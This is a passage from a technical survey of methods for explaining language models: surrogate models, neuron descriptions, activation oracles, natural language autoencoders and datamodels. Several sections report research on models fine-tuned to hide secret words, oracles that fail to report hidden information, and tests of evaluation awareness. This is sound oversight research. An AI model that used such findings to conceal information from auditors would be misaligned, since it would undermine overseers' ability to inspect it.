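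To test the selections, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write short biographies from lists of facts. They then ran each model twice more, once with only the selected facts and once without them. The table shows how much better the run with only the selected facts preserved a given sentence of the original biography, measured by whether the new text implies that sentence and by the sentence's probability. Higher values are better.

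| Method | Meaning, Llama | Meaning, Gemma | Probability, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 |
| Matching the wording of facts and response | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 |
| The target's explanation of itself | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 |

ESCI came close to LIME on the meaning measure, a good result for a method that makes no further queries. On the probability measure, simple word matching did far better than both. The researchers prefer the meaning measure because copied wording raises the probability of a sentence. ESCI learns from which sentences occur together, and the researchers call its results observational, not causal. It could select a fact that resembles the response even if the target would have written the same sentence without that fact.

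Both targets in the table are open models. For GPT-4o-mini, the one closed target, the researchers only compared ESCI's selections with other language models' judgments. In one case, a user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five." GPT-4o-mini answered with a story about a box of cookies. For one sentence of that answer, ESCI assigned 82% of the importance to the request for a simple explanation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned 80% to the question about "half a dozen". Either could be right, and the only way to find out would be to delete each of the user's sentences and ask GPT-4o-mini again.

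### How far models agree on which sentences matter

The eleven models in the deletion experiment by Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, were four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For a surrogate $S$ and a target $T$, they define two measures:

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(a_S, a_T).$$

Prediction fidelity, $F_{\text{pred}}$, compares the models' log-odds $\ell$ for each full prompt. Attribution fidelity, $F_{\text{attr}}$, compares the changes $a$ in those log-odds after each deletion. Because $r^2$ measures how well a straight line fits, it isn't affected by GPT-4.1's log-odds being several times larger than those of a small Llama model.

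The BoolQ medians mentioned earlier, 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions, cover all 55 pairs of models. Attribution fidelity ranged from 0.03 to 0.83, and the highest value was for two successive 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The median was 0.404 for pairs that matched a small open model with one the researchers could reach only through a company's interface.

When they deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168, while prediction fidelity stayed at 0.719. Randomness does not explain the fall, because the five open models they ran themselves give identical results every time, and agreement among those models fell just as far, from 0.399 to 0.165. A surrogate that finds the right sentence may therefore still be wrong about which word in it matters.

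To interpret the sentence-level figure, they estimated the lowest and highest values it could plausibly take. For the floor, they shuffled one model's scores among segments with the same position and role (instruction, passage or question) in prompts where each model had given the same answer. This removed any link between those scores and the segments' content, yet an $r^2$ of 0.175 remained. Nearly all of it came from the question, because deleting the question lowers every model's confidence in its answer. For passage sentences alone, the floor was 0.017 and the observed agreement was 0.404. The 0.175 floor applies to sentence deletions, so the word-level figure of 0.168 does not mean agreement on words was below chance.

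Rerunning each model gave a ceiling of at least 0.913 for every pair. Correcting for the noise between runs raised the median only to 0.455.

The repeated runs also showed that closed models change over time. Gemini gave identical results in all five repeats, but these results correlated at only 0.925 with those from two months earlier. Someone who has validated a surrogate against a closed model may need to repeat the validation after the company updates that model.

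Agreement was weaker still when the researchers replaced the instructions at the start of the prompt. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of about 0.84, but the shifts in their log-odds when the instructions changed were almost unrelated, with an $r^2$ below 0.1 in every condition. Using instructions optimised for one model on another lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average, so a developer who tunes a prompt on a cheap model can't assume that the gains will carry over to another.

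### Agreement on answers and on confidence

Much of the prediction fidelity comes, as noted earlier, from telling true statements from false ones, so it would be too simple to conclude that models agree on answers but disagree on the reasons. Suppose two models give log-odds of around +6 for every true statement and −6 for every false one. Their log-odds across all the prompts will be almost perfectly correlated, even if they differ on which true statements they are most confident about.

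Chlenski and colleagues separated the two effects by looking only at questions that both models answered correctly and that had the same correct answer. For true statements, prediction fidelity fell to 0.214 and attribution fidelity rose to 0.559. For false statements, they were 0.197 and 0.508. Prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in only two or three of the 55 pairs. So when two models are both right, they agree moderately on which sentences matter but only weakly in their confidence.

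Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing the best surrogate from several open models. Pairs of models with higher prediction fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity too (rank correlation 0.94). But a prediction fidelity of 0.7 doesn't mean that the surrogate's explanations will be 70% right.

### Why shared attention is weak evidence

Researchers can take internal measurements from an open surrogate that they can't take from a closed model, and attention is the easiest to collect. Chlenski and colleagues averaged the attention that each open model gave to each segment when producing its answer, and found a median $r^2$ of 0.904 between models. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose answers had little in common with the others', attended to much the same text. But attention in one model accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in another's sentence importance.

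Part of the reason is that attention is never negative. A sentence that supports "true" and one that supports "false" can receive equal attention even though their effects on the log-odds have opposite signs. Ignoring the sign helps only a little. On passage sentences, average attention accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation in the size of the effect, and about 10% after correcting for sentence length.

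The rest has to do with how a model turns its activations into an answer. At the last layer, the activations form a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The log-odds depend on how far that point lies along a single direction $v$, which runs from "false" to "true". If deleting a sentence moves the point by $\Delta z$, the sentence's importance is

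$$a = \lVert \Delta z \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos(\Delta z, v).$$

A large movement at right angles to $v$ has a cosine of zero and leaves the answer unchanged. For instance, a sentence about how caciocavallo tastes could affect much of what the model might write next without affecting whether it says the cheese is Italian. Most deletions in the experiment had cosines near zero.

Models agreed much more on the size of the movement ($r^2$ of 0.843) than on its angle to $v$ (0.201). Much of the agreement on size came from the instructions, since deleting those moves every model a long way. On passage sentences alone, $r^2$ was 0.599 for size and 0.137 for angle. But the angle can't be the whole explanation, because the same models agreed more on sentence importance (0.394) than on the angle.

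Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an access-validity inversion. Attention requires full access to a model but is a poor guide to which inputs matter, while deletion measures their effect directly and requires only answer probabilities. The size of the movement was more useful than attention, accounting for 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's effects on passage sentences. Like attention, though, it doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative.

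### Influence on text in general

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about how much models share. They gave ordinary documents to 16 open models from six families and used gradients to measure how much a small change in each token would affect a model's predictions of all later tokens. They then ranked the tokens by this influence. The correlation between a model's ranking and the average of the others was 0.772. The correlation for attention was higher, at 0.87 across 67 models, and fell to 0.02 when they compared attention on different documents.

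They also proved a theorem that helps explain the agreement. It assumes that both models respond smoothly to changes, that each prediction depends on the token just before it, and that the effect of distant tokens fades. Under these assumptions, if the models' next-token scores stay close under every small change to any one token, their patterns of influence must also be close. In their experiments, pairs of models with more similar predictions did have more similar patterns of influence. Models without an attention mechanism, such as Mamba, also shared the pattern, so it is not unique to models with attention.

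The two results are compatible because the papers measured different things. Maiorca and colleagues measured the size of the influence on every later word of a document, ignoring its direction. Chlenski and colleagues measured both the size and direction of the effect on one answer. Suppose a passage says that caciocavallo comes from southern Italy and then mentions that kashkaval, a similar cheese, comes from the Balkans. Two models might both rely heavily on the kashkaval sentence to predict the rest of the passage, while deleting it raises the probability one model gives to "Italy" and has no effect on the other's. The sentence would then have a similar general influence on both models despite its different effects on the answer.

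Differences in method widen the gap between 0.772 and 0.451. A correlation of 0.772 corresponds to an $r^2$ of about 0.6, which is closer to 0.451. Comparing a model with the average of fifteen others also gives higher agreement than comparing two individual models, because averaging removes the quirks of each. Finally, Maiorca and colleagues studied tiny changes to a token, whereas deleting a sentence is a large change.

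Their theorem doesn't justify the surrogate assumption either. It requires two models to give similar scores to all possible next tokens, both on the original text and after small changes to it. Giving the same true-or-false answer to the original prompt is much weaker agreement.

### Where Qwen can explain GPT-4o

Averages over a whole benchmark conceal large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues examined these differences using Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o in their set. For each prompt, they found the sentence in the passage whose deletion most weakened Qwen's answer, and used the size of that effect as a measure of support. Support is high when a single sentence states the answer, and low when the answer rests on the whole passage or on knowledge from training. Computing support requires no queries to GPT-4o.

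On the third of prompts with the highest support, the passage sentence that most influenced Qwen was also the one that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. On the high-support prompts, choosing a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and choosing the one that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time. So a good deal of Qwen's success came from cases where shared wording was enough to identify the sentence.

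The pattern held for other models. Across six targets, Qwen matched the target 76% to 86% of the time on high-support prompts and 43% to 53% on the rest, and Llama-3.1-8B did almost as well. Pairs of targets agreed with each other 78% of the time on Qwen's high-support prompts and 49% on the rest. On this measure, Qwen, an open model with 14 billion parameters, predicted GPT-4o's behavior about as well as another large model would have.

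Qwen, the surrogate, matched the targets slightly less often on the prompts where it was most confident (57%) than on the others (61%), so its confidence could not replace support as a guide to when it would match them. A model can be very confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any single sentence.

The surrogate answered "true" on 82% to 86% of high-support prompts. A passage usually states a true claim in one sentence, but a claim may be false because of something the passage leaves out, which deleting a sentence can't reveal. When Qwen answered "false", high support made much less difference. The match was 53% to 68% on high-support prompts and 44% to 52% on the rest.

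Qwen was least useful for explaining mistakes it didn't share. When a target gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the right one, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even on high-support prompts. When both gave the same wrong answer, the match was 66% to 80%. This supports Liu and colleagues' rule of going back to the target whenever the two models' answers differ. An auditor investigating an error that only the closed model makes therefore still has to pay to query it.

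## Language models that describe another model

Fitted formulas and open surrogates explain a target model by giving each word or sentence a score. A language model can instead explain it in English, such as "this neuron responds to legal clauses" or "without the hint, the answer would change to C". English can express far more than a list of scores, but a language model can also write a fluent description without any information about the target. Researchers have therefore had to design tests that a plausible guess would fail.

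### Describing neurons from examples

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. A neuron is one of the numbers a network computes at an intermediate step, and it "fires" when that number is positive. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describe the procedure, which many later projects copied:

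1. Run the target on a large collection of text and find the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly.
2. Show GPT-4 those passages and ask for a short description of what makes the neuron fire.
3. Give the description and another passage to a second language model, the simulator, which predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token.
4. Score the description by comparing these predictions with the neuron's true activations.

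The score is a correlation over tokens,

$$\text{score}(d) = \operatorname{corr}_t\big(a_t,\ \hat{a}_t(d)\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the true activation at token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t(d)$ is the simulator's prediction from description $d$. Suppose the description is "names of cheeses" and the passage is "Caciocavallo comes from southern Italy". The simulator predicts a high activation on "Caciocavallo" and zero on the other words. If the neuron does fire on cheeses, the score is close to 1. If it fires on place names, the predicted and true peaks fall on different words, and the score is slightly negative.

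Most descriptions did badly on this test, and only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had one that scored 0.8 or more. One reason is that a single neuron often fires on several unrelated things, so no short description fits it. Many researchers have therefore switched from neurons to features. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations down into a much larger set of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature is more likely than a neuron to have a single meaning.

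Feldhus and Kopf also object to the score itself. The simulator is another opaque language model, so a high score may reflect how well it guesses patterns rather than how good the description is. The score also doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the target's answer, so a description that predicts exactly when the neuron fires can score highly even if the neuron has no effect. Some later researchers therefore change the activation and check whether the output changes as the description implies.

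### Agents that choose their own tests

In OpenAI's procedure, GPT-4 worked from a fixed set of passages. An agent can instead choose an input, look at the output, and choose the next input to test its latest guess. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) measured how well this works. Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so they built more than 2,000 functions whose behaviour they knew and let the agent run them without seeing the code. A thousand functions take numbers, a thousand take strings of letters, and the rest take words. The language model Vicuna-13B produces the outputs of the word functions by following hidden instructions. One of these functions returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America.

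In one run, GPT-4 first tested the words "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". Only "car" produced a high output, 0.98 out of 1. GPT-4 then tried other vehicles and found high values for "bus" and "motorcycle" and low ones for "boat" and "helicopter". It concluded that the function detects ground transport. The correct answer was road transport, and GPT-4's conclusion didn't fit its own result for "train", which had scored only 0.13.

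For numbers and strings, the agent had to write code that reproduced the function's outputs. To check each English description, another language model used it to try to pick the one example out of three that fitted the function, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

| Type of function | GPT-4 choosing its own inputs | GPT-4 with ten fixed examples | GPT-4 with both |
|---|---|---|---|
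| Numbers (code) | 33% | not tested | not tested |
| Strings (code) | 23% | not tested | not tested |
| Strings (description) | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Words related to a concept (description) | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Facts, such as capitals (description) | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The two figures for strings differ so much because a vague description is often enough to pick one example out of three, but not to write working code.

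GPT-4's main weakness was its choice of inputs. It usually started with common words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds only to arachnids or *The New York Times*. Giving it ten fixed examples, only two of which were related to the concept, raised its score from 56% to 89%. It also missed exceptions that affected only a small part of a function's inputs, which is a serious failing for auditing because auditors are often looking for faults of this kind.

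These results are for 2023 models, and the weaker ones made elementary mistakes. Llama-2, for example, often invented a function's output without running it. Agents now take on harder investigations with better tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) tested whether agents could find the root cause of misbehavior that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Agents with a tool that translates activations into English found it more often than agents without one, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Part of that improvement comes from access to the target's activations, which FIND doesn't provide.

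### Training an explainer on the results of experiments

GPT-4 had no special training in describing other models. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first ran experiments on a target and then fine-tuned language models to predict the results. They used three tasks:

- **Feature descriptions.** The explainer receives a feature of the target and describes the text that activates it. The training answers are labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of automatically written descriptions.
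- **Activation patching.** The researchers run the target on a sentence like "Paris is the capital of" but replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes and, if so, what it becomes.
- **Input ablation.** The explainer sees a prompt and predicts whether the target's answer would change if the researchers removed part of it, and to what.

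The loss is the same for all three:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p\big(T(M,q) \mid q\big)\big].$$

Here $q$ is a question about the target $M$, $T(M,q)$ is the experimentally measured answer, and $p$ is the probability the explainer assigns to that answer. The explainer therefore learns from measurements of the target rather than from explanations that people find convincing. The target's parameters stay fixed, so even when a model is said to explain itself, a fine-tuned copy is explaining the original.

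For input ablation, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: The answer is B" to multiple-choice exam questions, with the letter chosen at random. They selected the prompts so that the hint changed the target's answer in about half of them. The table shows how often the explainer correctly predicted both whether the answer would change without the hint and what it would be.

| Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, without training |
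|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Training had a large effect. Before it, Qwen predicted a change 8.6% of the time. It named the right answer in 96.4% of cases where the hint made no difference, but in 10.3% of cases where it did. This fits earlier findings that models often use a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

The models also explained themselves better than they explained each other, averaging 73.6% and 57.4% respectively across the two targets. Neither model's general ability can account for that gap, since each model is the explainer once and the target once in both averages.

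However, a copy of the target can predict what the target would answer without the hint by answering the question as it normally would, so its success doesn't require any knowledge of how it uses hints. The task also saves no computation, because asking the explainer takes one run, and so does deleting the hint and running the target again. A trained explainer would be more useful for experiments that take many runs, such as testing combinations of sentences, than for this task, which only removes a one-line hint from the end of an exam question.

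On the activation patching task, Qwen was right about itself 64.0% of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 54.1% of the time. When the researchers trained Qwen without giving it the patched-in activation, it was still right 59.9% of the time. Most of its accuracy therefore came from the text of the prompt and the description of the experiment, and the activation added about four percentage points.

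### Does a model explain itself best?

Li, Guo and colleagues' main claim is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain the same computations. They call this the privileged access hypothesis. Their most detailed evidence comes from descriptions of features in Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers trained the explainers on features and tested them on two kinds of input. For features left out of training, another language model compared each description with the Neuronpedia label. For full activations, which the explainers had not seen in training, the score is the simulator correlation multiplied by 100. The last column shows how closely each model's activations match the target's on the same text.

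| Explainer | New features | Full activations | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | identical |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 | identical |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | not applicable |

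On full activations, the target far outperformed Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier release with the same architecture and similar training, did about as well as the target. If the target's advantage came from self-knowledge, Llama-3-8B should have done worse. Similarity in activations explains the result better, since the more similar a model's activations were to the target's, the higher it scored.

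The meaning of an activation's numbers depends on the network that produced them. Qwen therefore has to learn what Llama's numbers mean before it can describe one of Llama's activations. It learned this poorly, doing worse than copying the label of the most similar training feature. The large Llama had the same problem. It scored 12.6 when the researchers started with a random translation between the two models' activations, and 33.8 when they first trained the translation on ordinary text.

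In another experiment, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B explained Gemma-2-9B better than the model explained itself, scoring 57.1 on new features against 43.5. Following instructions well mattered more there than matching the target exactly. An auditor should therefore look for a model that is closely related to the target and writes good explanations, though for a closed model, usually only the company that built it has one.

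Li, Guo and colleagues compared only Qwen and Llama on the other two tasks, so a sibling might do as well as the target there too. Similarity clearly reduces the number of training examples needed. With 0.8% of the features, Llama reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its lower final score.

The Neuronpedia labels are unreliable. The simulator scored the trained Llama's descriptions of new features slightly higher than the labels (45.1 against 43.3). The researchers read 100 descriptions that had received the lowest possible grade and attributed about 44 of those grades to poor labels. For example, the label for a feature that fired on phrases like "rather than" mentioned computational and algorithmic terms, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. The value of training on experimental results therefore depends on the procedure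 that produces them, and deleting a hint is a much cleaner procedure than labelling a feature.

### Models that report how they weigh a decision

A model can also state how much importance it gives to each part of a decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether such statements are accurate. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condos. For each one they drew five random numbers between −100 and 100, giving the importance of attributes such as ceiling height. The decision-maker then picked the option with the higher total,

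$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the importance of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is how much of it the option has.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training data did not include how important each attribute was to the decision-maker. The researchers then had the models make 5,000 new choices and used regression to estimate how important each attribute actually was to those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report the importance of each attribute.

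The reported and estimated importances had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, so the reports accounted for 29% and 25% of the variation ($r^2$). Without fine-tuning, the same models had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 on the same questions, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. When the models were then trained on correct reports for half the decision-makers and tested on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This is close to the best figure the researchers cite for people reporting on their own choices, about 0.80.

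This second round of training also helped with new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. That result is harder to interpret because the model was guessing what someone like Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal, and common sense helps with both the choice and the report.

Plunkett and colleagues' experiment establishes that the models' reports contain information about their behaviour that an outsider couldn't have guessed. The researchers don't claim that the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have taught the model to choose as Macbeth does and, as a side effect, to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly. The model could then report that Macbeth likes low ceilings as it would any other fact from training, without examining how it makes the choice.

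Another test is whether a model predicts its own answers better than other models can. Plunkett and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Felix Binder and others, who fine-tuned models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without giving the response. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models did. But a model can do this by working out its response internally and reporting some property of it, such as its second word, which doesn't require identifying why it would respond that way. Li, Guo and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether models have privileged access to themselves or are just good at learning patterns that are visible from outside.

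### Asking questions about activations

Some explainers can answer any question about a target's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models to do this. To use such an oracle, a researcher runs the target on a prompt and records its activations. The oracle gets a different prompt, made up of placeholder tokens and a question such as "What is the secret word?". At each placeholder, the program adds a recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$:

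$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The scaling makes the addition as large as the oracle's own activation, so that it has a strong effect without swamping everything else.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions the target had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. The last kind needs no human labels, so any text can be used. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

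Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal information. Each model in one set gives hints about a secret word but never outputs it. The word doesn't appear in the prompt, so a correct answer has to come from the activations. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies and gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for open models named facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training. The target models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so an oracle is most useful when a model won't reveal the information in its own answers.

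Other researchers have since adopted the method. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes an oracle that receives activations from every layer of the target. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeats the question with the two options swapped, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last.

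### Reading or guessing

An oracle is itself a language model, so it may be answering from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using an earlier kind of activation reader that the oracles build on. One standard benchmark gives the target a text about, say, the United States and asks the reader for the country's currency. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reader got 64% of such questions right, and so did an ordinary Llama that saw only the text. For the Ministral model, the version that saw only the text did better than the reader, at 68% against 61%.

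They then fine-tuned targets on three sets of invented people, so that the target knew facts the reader didn't. In the first set, the facts fitted what you might guess from a person's name, and the reader got the country right 72% of the time. In the second set, they shuffled the facts among the people, and accuracy fell to 3%. The reader's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was guessing from the names. In the third set, both the people and the facts were made up, and the reader scored zero on every attribute.

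They also ran the reverse experiment, training the reader, but not the target, on the invented people. A faithful reader would have reported no facts about these people, but this one gave the "correct" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, attributing to the target facts it had never learned. These answers came from the reader's own training, and nothing in their wording shows this.

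On secret words, newer oracles can do more than guess, but they are still often wrong. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles, which were right between 17% and 65% of the time. Asking the oracles how confident they were didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. One oracle gave 100% for both a right and a wrong answer about a model hiding the word "blue". Asking the same question twenty times worked much better. The right answer came up in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in 10%.

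Accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from and whether the oracle is given candidate answers, which a user might not think to check. The oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through Qwen3.6-27B and 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through. Scoring a list of twenty candidate words, instead of letting the oracle write freely, raised accuracy for all four oracles and more than doubled it for one. An auditor can therefore learn more from an oracle by testing a specific suspicion than by asking an open question.

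Training an oracle on the very model under suspicion can make it worse. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide words such as "leaf" and "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy hiding a different word managed 71%, and those trained on the copy they were inspecting managed 35%. (These targets were probably easier than the ones in *Activation Oracles*, whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary chat.)

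A simple classifier could still recover the hidden word from the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had received the word but didn't report it. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present in the background of every training example, whatever the question. The effect was much smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret, which were harder for every oracle. Even so, an oracle's failure to report hidden information is weak evidence that there is none.

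### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and for most of what an activation contains, nobody knows the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, avoid this with a pair of models they call a natural language autoencoder. The first model describes an activation $h$ in English. The second sees only the description $z$ and tries to rebuild the activation, producing $\hat{h}(z)$. They train both to reduce the squared error and report the share of the variation that the rebuilt activations capture,

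$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. This is the same $R^2$ that measures how well a fitted formula predicts new deletions. The autoencoders started at 0.3 to 0.4, after preliminary training on summaries of text, and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two models could have developed a private code, in which a description meant one thing to people and another to the second model. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. This lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

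A description can help rebuild an activation and still contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Such errors were common, and their rate didn't fall with training. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

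These checks work only for statements about the text, which anyone can read. Statements about what the model is "thinking" are much harder to verify. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that even a seemingly absurd description, such as one about dogs when the text is a recipe, might reflect something in the model's computation.

Researchers can test such statements by editing them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activations suggested that it was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. About half the time, the poem then ended with "mouse" or "house". In another test, the system prompt contained a formula rewarding even numbers,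 and Claude gave even numbers to users who had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude give odd numbers more often, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Descriptions that pass this test capture something that affects the output, which a correct summary of the prompt might not.

A description can also suggest where to look in the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written entirely in English. The descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it produced any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. That makes the explanation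 likely, but measuring how much of the behaviour these examples caused would require retraining the model without them.

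## Retraining on parts of the data and predicting the result

Retraining a model without some suspect examples measures the effect of removing only those examples, so anyone with a different suspicion has to train the model again. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) avoided this by training many copies in advance, each on a different random part of the data. They then fitted a formula, which they called a datamodel, to predict the result for parts they hadn't tried. This is the same kind of regression that LIME and ContextCite run on a prompt, with training examples in place of words or sentences.

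### How a datamodel works

1. Choose a query, such as a photograph for the model to classify.
2. Draw a random subset of the training data, say half of it.
3. Train a new copy of the model on that subset and record its output on the query.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples each subset included.

For a training set of $n$ examples, the formula is

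$$\hat f(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if subset $S$ includes example $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the credit that example $i$ receives. Ilyas and colleagues fitted the coefficients with Lasso, since most training examples probably have little to do with any one query. The formula uses no information about what the examples contain.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained 300,000 copies of an image classifier on random halves of the training set. Each copy was small enough to train in 17 seconds on one graphics processor. For each test photograph, they recorded the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They used the same 300,000 copies to fit a datamodel for each of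 the 10,000 test photographs, so the additional datamodels didn't require training more classifiers.

On new random halves of the training data, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, each averaged over 100 copies of the model trained on the same half. Ilyas and colleagues say they had little reason to expect a linear formula to predict so well, and they leave the explanation as an open question.

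A datamodel can also help find a small set of training examples that an answer depends on. For each of 300 test photographs, the researchers removed the training images with the largest coefficients, retrained the classifier, and checked whether it now got the photograph wrong. Removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to cause an error for about half of the photographs, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth of the photographs.

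Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this kind of prediction into a test for any attribution method, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which researchers later adapted to prompts. The original version draws new random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, trains a model on each, and computes

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(S_j)\big\},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\big\}\Big),$$

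where $f(S_j)$ is the actual output on the query, $\tau_i$ is the method's score for example $i$, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation over the $m$ subsets. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are enough to compute an LDS, while fitting accurate datamodels can take tens or hundreds of thousands. Researchers can therefore use LDS to check cheaper methods, such as gradient approximations to retraining.

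Summing scores in the formula assumes that credit is additive, meaning that the importance of a group of examples equals the sum of its members' scores. According to Park and colleagues, most attribution methods make this assumption.

### Two documents that teach the same fact

Suppose a training set has three documents. Documents 1 and 2 say that caciocavallo comes from Italy, and document 3 is about tax law. A model answers a question about the cheese correctly with probability 0.9 if its training data includes document 1, document 2 or both, and with probability 0.1 if it includes neither.

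The three documents have eight possible subsets. In the four that include document 1, the average probability of a right answer is 0.9. In the four that don't, it is 0.5, because document 2 is present in half of them. Least squares therefore gives document 1 an effect of 0.4. Document 2 also gets 0.4, document 3 gets 0, and the intercept is 0.3.

| Documents about the cheese | Actual probability | Prediction |
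|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| One | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.1 |

With both documents, the formula predicts a probability above 1. It also predicts that removing document 1 from the full set would lower the probability by 0.4, when the probability would not change. Its LDS is still 0.82, the same as for the A-or-B prompt.

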